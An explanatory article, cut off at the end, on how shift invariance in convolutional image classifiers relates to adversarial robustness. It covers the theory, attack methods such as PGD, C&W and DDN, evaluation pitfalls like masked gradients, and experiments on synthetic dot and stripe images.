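# Shift Invariance and Adversarial Robustness in Image Classifiers

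## Shift invariance, adversarial attacks and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. The standard design has long been the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over the image because an object's label shouldn't depend on where it appears. The exact form of this idea is shift invariance, which means that the classifier gives the same output when its input image moves. These networks are also known to err on images whose pixel values have been changed slightly, often too faintly for a person to notice. Someone with access to a trained network can compute such a change, which researchers call an adversarial perturbation. They call a network robust to the extent that such changes do not alter its answers.

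In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argued that invariance to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge, can be one cause of adversarial vulnerability. On their account, networks with less shift invariance, such as AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and fully connected networks (which have no filters), should withstand attacks better than ResNets, which are later and deeper convolutional networks. If the argument holds, a property that engineers value because it improves accuracy can also make classifiers easier to attack, and designers might gain robustness by giving up invariances that a task does not need.

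A one-pixel shift is almost invisible, but it can change many pixel values, so the shifted image may differ greatly from the original in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. An adversarial perturbation leaves everything in place and changes the pixel values slightly. Because these are different kinds of change, a network can tolerate shifts and still be fragile to adversarial perturbations, which is the combination at issue here.

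### From convolution to invariance

A convolutional layer slides a filter, typically a 3×3 grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, and these sums form a feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position (weight sharing), a filter that responds to a vertical edge at the top left responds equally to that edge at the bottom right. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every pixel, so the network has to learn to detect the edge separately at each position.

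Weight sharing by itself gives equivariance, which is weaker than invariance. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, defines the two as follows, with F for the network or layer and x for the image:

Equivariance: F(shift(x)) = shift(F(x))

Invariance: F(shift(x)) = F(x)

When an image shifts, equivariant features shift with it, while an invariant output does not change. The usual non-linear step between layers, which replaces negative values with zero, preserves equivariance because it acts on each value separately. Global average pooling, a layer near the end of the network, averages each feature map over all positions. This turns equivariance into invariance because an average does not depend on where the values are.

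When a photograph shifts to the right, a strip of it disappears and something has to fill the gap on the left. A circular shift moves the strip into the gap, and much of the work on the subject uses circular shifts because they lose no pixels. Singla and colleagues use "shift" to mean a circular shift, and they state when a network is exactly invariant to such shifts. The network must consist of convolutional or local pooling layers, then one global pooling layer, then any number of fully connected layers. The convolutional and local pooling layers must use circular padding in "same" mode, which means that a filter reaching over one edge takes its values from the opposite edge and that, apart from striding, the feature map keeps the size of its input.

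Even then, the guarantee covers only some shifts if the network uses strides. A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position, which saves memory and computation. If the layers have strides p₁ to p_N, invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by whole multiples of the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N.

For example, two layers of stride 2 reduce a row of 16 pixels to eight values and then to four, which the global pooling layer averages. Shifting the input by four pixels moves the first feature map by two places and the second by one, so the pooling layer averages the same four values in a different order. The same happens with shifts of 8 and 12 pixels. A two-pixel shift moves the first feature map by one place, so the second layer computes its output at positions it previously skipped. With a one-pixel shift, this already happens in the first layer.

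Each added strided layer reduces the set of shifts for which equivariance is guaranteed. Zhang tracked this loss on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide colour images in ten classes, using VGG, an older convolutional network with five blocks that each end in a stride-2 pooling layer. Equivariance was exact up to the first strided step. After that it held only for even shifts, and each further step doubled the period. After five steps the period is 32 pixels, the full width of the image, and a circular shift of that size leaves the image unchanged. The exact guarantee therefore covers no shift that actually moves the image, and any other invariance the network shows is approximate.

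### What breaks invariance in practice

Striding harms shift invariance through aliasing, a distortion in which high frequencies appear as low ones because a layer samples the signal too coarsely. Zhang gives an example with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs yields 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one place before pooling yields 1, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so a later global pooling layer cannot remove the difference.

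*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) explains why this happens in terms of frequencies. Let S be the sum of all values in a signal before sampling, and let A be the alternating sum, in which every second value counts as negative. The values at even positions add up to (S + A)/2 and those at odd positions to (S − A)/2. A stride-2 layer keeps one set and discards the other, and a one-pixel shift switches between them. A measures the signal's component at the highest frequency it can carry, and unless A is zero, the shift changes the average of the values kept. In Zhang's example, taking the maximum at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, so S is 6 and A is −2, and the two sets add up to 2 and 4. Blurring the signal before sampling reduces A, which is the principle behind the anti-aliased networks discussed later.

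Azulay and Weiss found that shifting an image by a single pixel can have a 30% chance of changing a trained network's output. Chaman and Dokmanić build on this work.

Image borders can also break shift invariance. Most practical networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so a filter near the edge combines image content with zeros, and the same object produces different features there than in the middle. Chaman and Dokmanić note that small differences at the boundary grow from layer to layer and spread inwards, eventually destroying invariance even in a network without strides. Networks with zero padding still stay roughly invariant after training, so padding usually disrupts invariance less than strides do.

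Replacing global pooling with a fully connected layer breaks shift invariance more severely. AlexNet and other early designs flatten the last feature maps into one list and give every entry its own weight, so a feature that moves by one place is multiplied by a different weight. ResNets and most later convolutional networks use global pooling instead, partly because it needs far fewer parameters.

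Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. They tested versions of VGG-16, which normally ends in fully connected layers, on images from 160 classes of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, shifting the images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The original version lost 0.09 in accuracy on average relative to centred images (on a scale from 0 to 1). A variant that added pooling layers but still flattened the feature maps also lost 0.09, although it had the highest accuracy averaged over all positions of the versions tested. Replacing the fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single final layer reduced the loss to 0.06. This replacement also cut the number of trainable parameters from about 5.2 million to 82,080, so the experiment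 does not fully separate the effect of removing location information from the effect of shrinking the network.

In a companion test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of a simple network with global pooling rose and fell periodically as the shift grew. It peaked at multiples of the pooling size, as the rule about strides predicts.

### Consistency, and what it misses

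Hardly any network in use meets the exact conditions for shift invariance, so researchers measure how close a network comes. The usual measure is consistency, the percentage of cases in which a classifier gives an image the same label before and after a random shift, or after each of two random shifts. Zhang uses two random shifts. Singla and colleagues compare labels before and after one shift for their small networks and use Zhang's published scores for large ones.

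Consistency takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it measures only whether the predicted label stays the same across shifts. A network that labels every picture "truck" would score 100. A network's confidence can also vary widely while its label stays the same, so Zhang separately measured how much the probability of the correct class varies across shifts. This limits what consistency can show about robustness, because the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a label depends on the image's distance from the boundary between two classes, which consistency does not measure.

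The score also depends on which shifts the tester uses. Chaman and Dokmanić used circular shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 32 on ImageNet. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are harder than whole-pixel shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution) with a shift-invariant sampling scheme scored 100.0 on whole-pixel shifts and 94.0 on half-pixel shifts.

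The score also depends on how image borders are handled. In Chaman and Dokmanić's experiments, one ResNet design scored exactly 100% with circular padding and circular shifts, but 95.12% with zero padding and shifts made by cropping a slightly larger image. Both figures are correct, but a table that mixed the two procedures would be misleading.

Through training, a network can learn shift invariance that its architecture does not provide. Adding shifted copies to the training images raised the consistency of Zhang's VGG network on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 96.6%. This learned invariance seems to hold mainly for images that resemble the training set. A ResNet that Chaman and Dokmanić trained on shifted images had a consistency of 97.84% on ordinary test images but 84.94% on the same images turned upside down. Networks with invariance built in stayed at 100% on both. *Accurate Shift Invariant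 Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) likewise states that training on shifted data helps against small shifts but does not enforce true invariance.

A network that is invariant for every possible input can therefore have the same score as one that is invariant only for pictures like those it was trained on. The theorems behind the 2021 claim concern the first kind, but most of the trained networks that people compare are at least partly of the second kind. Singla and colleagues write that it is not clear that consistency fully captures what they mean by shift invariance.

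### Budgets and the PGD attack

Measuring robustness first requires deciding what counts as a small change to an image. Researchers usually set a budget, written epsilon or ε, for the largest perturbation allowed. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. An l-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single value. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an attack as successful if the network mislabels the altered image, the perturbation is within the budget, and the pixel values remain valid, usually between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same percentage without any attack.

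L-infinity and l2 budgets are not interchangeable. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a perturbation with an l2 (Euclidean) length of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a common l-infinity budget for that data, 8/255, permits perturbations with an l2 length of up to about 1.74, while a common l2 budget is 0.5. An attacker with the l2 budget, however, can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. The same l-infinity budget also permits a much larger l2 length on a large photograph than on a small one, which matters when comparing results across datasets.

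Within a budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does most harm. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct label, and let gₜ be the gradient of L with respect to the pixel values of the current image xₜ. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For an l-infinity budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

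xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here α is the step size. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, depending only on the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed region by cutting back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. For an l2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂)

In this case, Π shortens the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer. In both cases, the attack also keeps pixel values within their valid range and often starts from a random point inside the budget.

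Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that this simple procedure works well. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD could still fail on other networks, and the robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. Singla and colleagues used ten steps of size ε/5 with one random restart. Ten steps can cover 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, but ten steps and one restart are few by present standards.

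PGD can also be used for defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed images that an attack generates afresh as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues defined the aim as choosing the network's weights to minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. PGD approximates the highest loss for each image, and ordinary training minimises the average. Adversarial training can change robustness a great deal whatever the architecture, so a fair comparison of architectures has to use the same training method for each.

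### Distances, masked gradients and stronger attacks

Some attacks drop the fixed budget and ask how small a successful perturbation can be. Their result is a distance for each image, which is useful where an accuracy would mean little, as in a toy problem with a single image per class. The problem is harder than the one PGD solves, because "the label must be wrong" is not a condition that a simple projection can enforce. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turned the condition into a penalty. Their attack, known as C&W, minimises

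‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and, in the version that accepts any wrong label, f is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, set to zero once that lead has gone. The constant c needs a separate search for every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found best values on MNIST from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

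Their own attack, DDN, does not need the constant. It starts with a trial radius around the original image. Each iteration adds a gradient step of fixed length to the perturbation. It then shrinks the radius by a small factor if the current image already fools the network, or enlarges it by the same factor if not, and rescales the perturbation to the new radius. DDN returns the closest successful image it has found. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures this took under ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for C&W. Singla and colleagues use DDN for their simplest example. Like PGD, DDN can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, since the search may have missed a closer adversarial image.

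All of these attacks follow gradients, and a gradient can be useless without the network being robust. Researchers then speak of masked gradients. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for L, shows how easily this comes about. If p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y and z_i is its raw score for class i, the gradient of the loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all classes other than y.

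When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole expression is close to zero, and computer arithmetic often rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying every raw score by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved version of PGD using this loss left it with a robust accuracy of 79.67%, but a more varied set of attacks reduced that to 40.22%. The network's raw scores were very large, and it used no deliberate trick at inference time. The same error can affect comparisons between architectures, because PGD with cross-entropy loss can make the more confident of two networks look more robust.

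Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year owed their apparent strength to masking. They listed warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access;
- an unlimited budget fails to fool the network every time;
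- random sampling finds adversarial images that gradients miss;
- a larger budget brings no more success.

Passing these checks is reassuring but does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of masking and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

A more practical safeguard is to run several different kinds of attack and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle. It includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when the raw scores are rescaled. It also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack was tested on 49 published models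 without a random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one model, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack and covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

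## Theory: what shift invariance does to the distance between classes

Attacks such as DDN may overestimate how far an image lies from the boundary between two classes, but for a linear classifier a short formula gives the exact distance. Singla and colleagues therefore start with linear classifiers and prove how much shift invariance reduces this distance. They then show that certain very wide neural networks learn the same boundary.

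A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values, called the score, and assigns the class by whether the score is above or below a threshold T. For an image x with d pixel values and a weight vector w, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The images that score exactly T form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular, or normal, to it. We can always rescale w and T so that w has length 1, and the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary is then |w·x − T|. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in the class above T and the highest score in the class below T.

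Singla and colleagues require only that all circular shifts of an image fall in the same class, not that they get the same score. Their proof treats the image as a single row of d pixels, which has d shifts, counting the unshifted image. The argument is the same in two dimensions.

### Why only overall brightness counts

The proof of their Theorem 1 starts by adding up all d shifts of an image. Each pixel value visits every position exactly once, so the sum is a uniform image in which every pixel equals x₁ + … + x_d. All detail has gone, and only the DC component is left, which is the constant part of the signal:

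DC(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d) / √d

Because the score is linear, averaging it over all shifts amounts to scoring the average image. This gives

average score over all shifts = DC(w) × DC(x)

For example, take a row of four pixels with values 3, 1, 0, 0 and weights 1, 0, 0, 0. The four shifts score 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1. The DC components are 4/2 = 2 for the image and 1/2 for the weights, and their product is also 1.

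Now suppose that some w and T separate two classes together with all their shifts. Let a be any image from the lower class and b any image from the upper one. Every shift of a scores below T, so the average does too, and the average for b lies above T:

DC(w) × DC(a) < T < DC(w) × DC(b)

DC(w) cannot be zero, because both outer terms would then be zero. Dividing by DC(w) shows that DC(a) is smaller than DC(b) for every such pair if DC(w) is positive, and larger for every pair if it is negative. Separation is therefore possible only if every image in one class has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other. When that condition holds, equal weights of 1/√d separate the classes, because the score is then the image's DC component.

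Suppose DC(w) is positive. The lowest score among the shifts of b is at most their average score, and the highest score among the shifts of a is at least their average score. The margin, which is the gap between that lowest score and that highest score, is therefore at most DC(w) × (DC(b) − DC(a)). For weights of length 1, DC(w) is at most 1, with equality only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights therefore give the widest possible margin, DC(b) − DC(a). Any other weights lower this bound and also let the scores vary from shift to shift, which can reduce the margin further because it depends on the worst shifts. With many images in each class, the margin is the difference in DC between the darkest image of the brighter class and the brightest image of the darker one.

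The same reasoning applies to other transformations. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) proved that a linear network invariant to a finite group of transformations gives the same output for an image as for the average of all its transformed copies. How much information the average loses depends on the group. Averaging an image with its mirror image removes only the differences between left and right. Circular shifts are an extreme case because they can move any pixel to any position, so the average is a uniform grey.

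Theorem 1 cannot describe ordinary convolutional networks directly. Average brightness does not distinguish cats from trucks, so a network that can tell them apart must have a non-linear boundary. The theorem is relevant to neural networks only where there is reason to expect them to learn a linear or nearly linear boundary.

### One white dot and one black dot

Singla and colleagues illustrate the theorem with what may be the simplest classification problem. Each class contains one image, with a white dot on a grey background in one class and a black dot on a grey background in the other. The dots are at the same pixel, and the pixel values are 0 for grey, 1 for white and −1 for black.

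Without shift invariance, the best linear classifier gives that pixel a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, with a threshold of 0. The images score 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. Each image lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and an attacker has to erase the dot to reach it.

A shift-invariant classifier has to give every pixel the same weight. The DC components are 1/√d and −1/√d, so the margin shrinks to 2/√d and each image is 1/√d from the boundary. The attacker now darkens every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/d, which leaves the dot visible but brings the total brightness to zero. This perturbation has length √(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d. For an image of 28×28 pixels, the distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. For 224×224 pixels, a usual input size for ImageNet networks, it is 1/224, or about 0.0045.

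The loss is greater still in the l-infinity measure. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Without invariance, the score is 1 and this sum is 1, so the attacker needs ε = 1. With invariance, the score is 1/√d and the sum is √d, so ε = 1/d is enough. No other shift-invariant choice of weights forces the attacker to use a larger ε. At 28×28 pixels, 1/d is about 0.0013, roughly a sixth of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. An 8-bit file cannot store a change that small, but darkening 128 pixels by one level each would also make the score negative.

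How large the loss is depends on the picture. For any image x and its negative −x, the distance to the boundary is the length of x without invariance and the absolute value of DC(x) with it. The ratio of the two is the absolute average pixel value divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. A few cases show the range:

- Two uniform images, one bright and one dark, lose nothing. Shifting does not alter them, and with pixel values of c and −c the distance is c√d with or without invariance.
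- A white square that covers a quarter of a grey image loses half its distance.
- An image whose pixel values average zero loses everything, since no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate it from its negative.

For a white patch on grey, the ratio is the square root of the fraction of the image that the patch covers. In the dot example, the ratio therefore falls steeply as the image grows, because the dot stays one pixel wide. If a higher resolution enlarged the dot along with the image, the ratio would stay the same.

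The comparison also measures distance only at the position used in training, which favours the classifier without invariance. If the dot moves to another pixel, that classifier gives it a score of 0, exactly on the boundary, and the slightest change decides the label. Its margin over all shifted copies is zero, compared with 2/√d for the invariant classifier. Chen and Zhu prove a general version of this for linear networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When the margin is measured over all transformed copies, the invariant network has at least as wide a margin as a fully connected network trained on the original images. They also prove that a linear fully connected network trained on all the transformed copies ends up with the same boundary as the invariant one. Their result covers circular shifts, which only rearrange pixels and so preserve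 distances.

In the linear case, then, robustness falls because the classifier has to classify every shifted copy correctly, whether the architecture or the training data imposes that requirement. The requirement is unnecessary if the dots always appear in one place, but if they can appear anywhere, no linear classifier can achieve a distance of 1.

### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

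Singla and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to extend the result to neural networks. A kernel k(z, x) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input z by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient chosen so that the predictions fit the training labels. Earlier work had shown that the weights of an extremely wide network barely move from their random starting values during training. In the limit of infinite width, gradient descent on the squared error gives the same predictions as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel depends only on the architecture and on how the weights are initialised.

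For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and the usual non-linear step, known as ReLU, the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) × [2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ]

where φ is the angle between z and x, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Theorem 2 concerns two training points that are exact opposites, x with label 1 and −x with label −1. The dot images are such a pair. Setting φ to 0 and to π gives k(x, x) = 2‖x‖² and k(x, −x) = 0, so the fitted function is

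g(z) = [k(z, x) − k(z, −x)] / (2‖x‖²)

If z makes an angle φ with x, it makes an angle π − φ with −x. Both angles have the same sine, so the sine terms cancel in the subtraction. The terms containing φ also cancel, which leaves 2 z·x, and therefore

g(z) = z·x / ‖x‖²

The kernel is strongly non-linear, but the function it learns from this pair is linear. Its decision boundary is perpendicular to x and lies ‖x‖ from each training point (1 for the dots), the largest distance any classifier can achieve for both.

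The convolutional counterpart in Theorem 2 has one layer of filters with circular padding, followed by ReLU and global average pooling. Its kernel K(z, x) cuts both images into all their overlapping patches, as many as there are pixels, and averages k over every pair of patches. For each pair of patches the cancellation works as before and leaves twice their product. Adding up all the patches of an image gives a patch in which every entry is the sum of the image's pixels. With q pixels in a patch, the difference is

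K(z, x) − K(z, −x) = (2q/d²) × (sum of z) × (sum of x)

Dividing by the value of this expression at z = x, as the fit to the labels requires, leaves

g(z) = (sum of z) / (sum of x)

The result depends only on total brightness, not on the filter size. The normal of the boundary is the vector of all ones, as in Theorem 1, and the distance for the dot images is 1/√d. The derivation fails if the pixels of x sum to zero, but the theorem excludes this case by requiring an invertible kernel matrix.

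The theory covers a narrow case, an infinitely wide network with a single hidden layer and no biases, trained on only two images, each the negative of the other. Singla and colleagues note that the networks they trained on the dots did not meet all these conditions but still came close to the predicted distances.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, use the identity ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2 to show that a bias-free network with one hidden layer is the sum of a linear function and an even one, which takes the same value at x and −x. If such a network expresses an odd function, which reverses sign when x does, that function must be linear. The paper also shows that such a network, trained from small weights on data with this odd symmetry, learns in the same way as a linear network, only more slowly. Two opposite images with opposite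 labels have this symmetry, so the linear boundary of the fully connected network does not depend on infinite width, although this proof requires certain conditions on the initial weights.

A similar argument limits the convolutional network's robustness at any width and after any training. Let f be the network's output. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the non-linearity cancels in f(x) − f(−x), leaving a constant times the sum of the pixels of x. Subtracting 1/d from every pixel of the white-dot image gives an image z whose pixels sum to zero, so f(z) = f(−z) and the network must give z and −z the same label. But z is 1/√d from the white dot, and −z is 1/√d from the black dot. A network that labels both dots correctly must therefore misclassify at least one of z and −z, or put both exactly on the boundary.

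This argument applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and no biases. Zhang et al. give an example of a deeper bias-free network that computes a nonlinear odd function, and a network with biases can avoid this limit even with one hidden layer.

### How much of the loss invariance itself causes

A classifier can be exactly shift-invariant without being linear. One such classifier compares a new image with every shifted copy of the white-dot and black-dot images and chooses the class of the closest copy. Shifting the new image rearranges these distances but does not change the smallest one, so the label stays the same.

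The squared distance from an image z to a white dot at pixel p is ‖z‖² − 2z_p + 1, so the closest white dot is at the brightest pixel. Likewise, the closest black dot is at the darkest pixel. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore classifies z as white if its brightest pixel is further above grey than its darkest pixel is below it. To reach the boundary from the white-dot image, an attacker can dim the dot and darken another pixel by amounts that add up to 1. The smallest such perturbation changes each of these two pixels by 1/2 and has length √(1/4 + 1/4) = √2/2, or about 0.71, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

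No shift-invariant classifier can keep both images more than √2/2 from its boundary. A white dot at one pixel and a black dot at another are only √2 apart and must get different labels, so at least one of them lies within √2/2 of the boundary. Shifts preserve the distances between images, so the same limit holds for the dots in their original positions. In this example, invariance therefore reduces the best achievable distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.71, and the linear boundary causes the rest of the loss.

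| Classifier for the two dots | l2 distance | l2 distance at 28×28 pixels | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, not shift-invariant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, shift-invariant | 1/√d | 0.036 | 1/d |
| Nearest neighbour over all shifts | √2/2 | 0.71 | 1/2 |

A small convolutional network with two filters, each one pixel wide, can do almost as well. For a pixel value p, the first filter computes ReLU(p − 1/2) and the second computes ReLU(−p − 1/2), where −1/2 is the bias. After global average pooling, the network outputs the first average minus the second. The output is positive for a white dot and negative for a black dot, wherever the dot is. Neither filter responds to values between −1/2 and 1/2, so a faint change spread across the whole image has no effect. Reducing the output to zero requires halving the brightness of the dot, a perturbation of length 0.5, and producing the wrong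 label requires a perturbation longer than 0.71.

The standard convolutional design thus includes shift-invariant solutions that are robust at any image size. The 1/√d loss appears when training converges to the linear solution instead. Theorem 2 proves that this happens in one setting, and the trained networks that came close to 1/√d suggest that it happens somewhat more widely. There is no such proof for photographs. How much robustness invariance takes away there depends on how close an image of one class can come to some shifted image of another, and the loss may be small if the classes look different in every position. Even in toy problems, the effect can go the other way. On the sine-wave data described in the next section, the convolutional network was more robust.

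### Adversarial examples in random networks

If shift invariance were necessary for adversarial examples, fully connected networks would not have them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that most of them do, at least before training. They considered fully connected ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost every such network, and for most inputs x, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, apart from a factor that grows slowly with d. (Singla and colleagues cite the distance as ‖x‖/d, which is much smaller than the bound in the paper.)

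The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient. If the input x is scaled to have length √d, a typical pixel value is about 1, and with high probability the output is no larger than about √(log d). The gradient's length stays above a fixed constant throughout a neighbourhood of x, because enough units in every layer stay active to pass a change through. Moving the input against the gradient by a distance of order √(log d) is therefore enough to make the output cross zero, and this distance is small compared with the input's length of √d.

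In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled every image to a length of 28 and attacked 1,000 of the images by gradient descent. For most, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

The dot images have length 1, so by this bound a random fully connected network would typically have a boundary about 1/√d away from them, the same order as a trained shift-invariant one. The boundary of a random linear classifier is similarly close, because in high dimensions a random normal is almost at right angles to any given image. Training on the two dots turns the normal of the fully connected classifier towards the image and raises the distance to 1. The shift-invariant linear classifier cannot improve in this way because its normal must remain the vector of all ones.

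*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth also have adversarial examples. Daniely applies the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position of the input. Since the first layer's weights are random, with no preferred direction, rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of the network's output. The network gives positive outputs on a reasonable share of the rotated inputs and negative outputs on another. In a space of many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that takes up a reasonable share of the space, so the original input almost certainly has a neighbour with the opposite label.

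The distance in this result is again about ‖x‖/√d, but here d is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound is not useful for ordinary images. The proof also shows only that the adversarial examples exist, not how to find them.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both limitations. They proved that one gradient step reaches an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of input values, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. They assume a fixed depth, layers that do not widen, and a smooth non-linearity instead of ReLU. Their networks end in a fully connected layer, so they are convolutional but not shift-invariant. The same is true of the ReLU networks in Daniely's proof.

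A network can therefore have adversarial examples very close to its inputs even if it is not shift-invariant and uses no convolution. Random networks of both designs are about equally fragile, so any difference between the designs must arise in training.

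## Experiments on synthetic signals

Fully connected and convolutional networks are about equally fragile before training, so Singla and colleagues trained one of each on the white dot and the black dot. They built the convolutional network to be exactly invariant to circular shifts. They then ran the DDN attack on each training image and recorded the length of the perturbation it found.

The average length was close to 1 for the fully connected network. For the convolutional network, it was about 1/√d and fell steeply as the images grew, close to the theoretical curve for an infinitely wide network.

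The adversarial images also look as the theory predicts. In a workshop version of the paper, Singla and colleagues show them for 225-pixel images, where 1/√d is about 0.067. A perturbation with this norm, spread evenly, darkens each pixel by 1/225, or just over half a grey level in an 8-bit image. The altered white-dot image looks the same as the original, but the convolutional network labels it a black dot. To fool the fully connected network, the attack had to erase the dot, leaving a plain grey image that a person could not label either.

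DDN can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but can't underestimate it, so the convolutional network is certainly fragile. The distance measured for the fully connected network could in principle be too large because DDN failed to find a closer example, but the size of that distance and the grey images both match the theory.

### Two stripes

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tried a similar task to help explain why convolutional networks had done worst in their tests on ImageNet models. Their two images are 224 pixels wide and have a black stripe in the centre of a grey background, vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. They trained three networks of similar size on this pair and attacked the networks with C&W and DDN.

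| Network | Parameters | C&W distance (l2) | DDN distance (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 |

Both attacks give upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial image, so the smaller value is the better estimate, and C&W gives it in every row. On the transformer, DDN missed adversarial images much closer than the ones it found. The ranking is the same with either attack.

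The convolutional network's distance is half that of the fully connected one, a much smaller reduction than the factor of 224 that the theory gives for dots at this image size. Neither theorem covers the stripes. If one stripe is the other turned by 90 degrees, the two images are not negatives of each other, and they have the same total brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them. The convolutional network must therefore have learned a non-linear boundary.

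The attack on the fully connected network added a single stripe through the centre of the image, in the orientation of the other class, while the attack on the convolutional network added such stripes all over the image. Benz and colleagues attribute this difference to shift invariance. The fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, and its training images had stripes only in the centre, so a stripe elsewhere has little effect on it. The convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it responds to a stripe wherever it lies.

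A simple calculation shows why an attacker gains from repetition. Suppose that the network adds up its responses over all positions and that each response is proportional to the strength of the stripe. One stripe of strength E then has the same effect as k stripes of strength E/k. The length of the perturbation, however, falls from E to

√(k × (E/k)²) = E/√k

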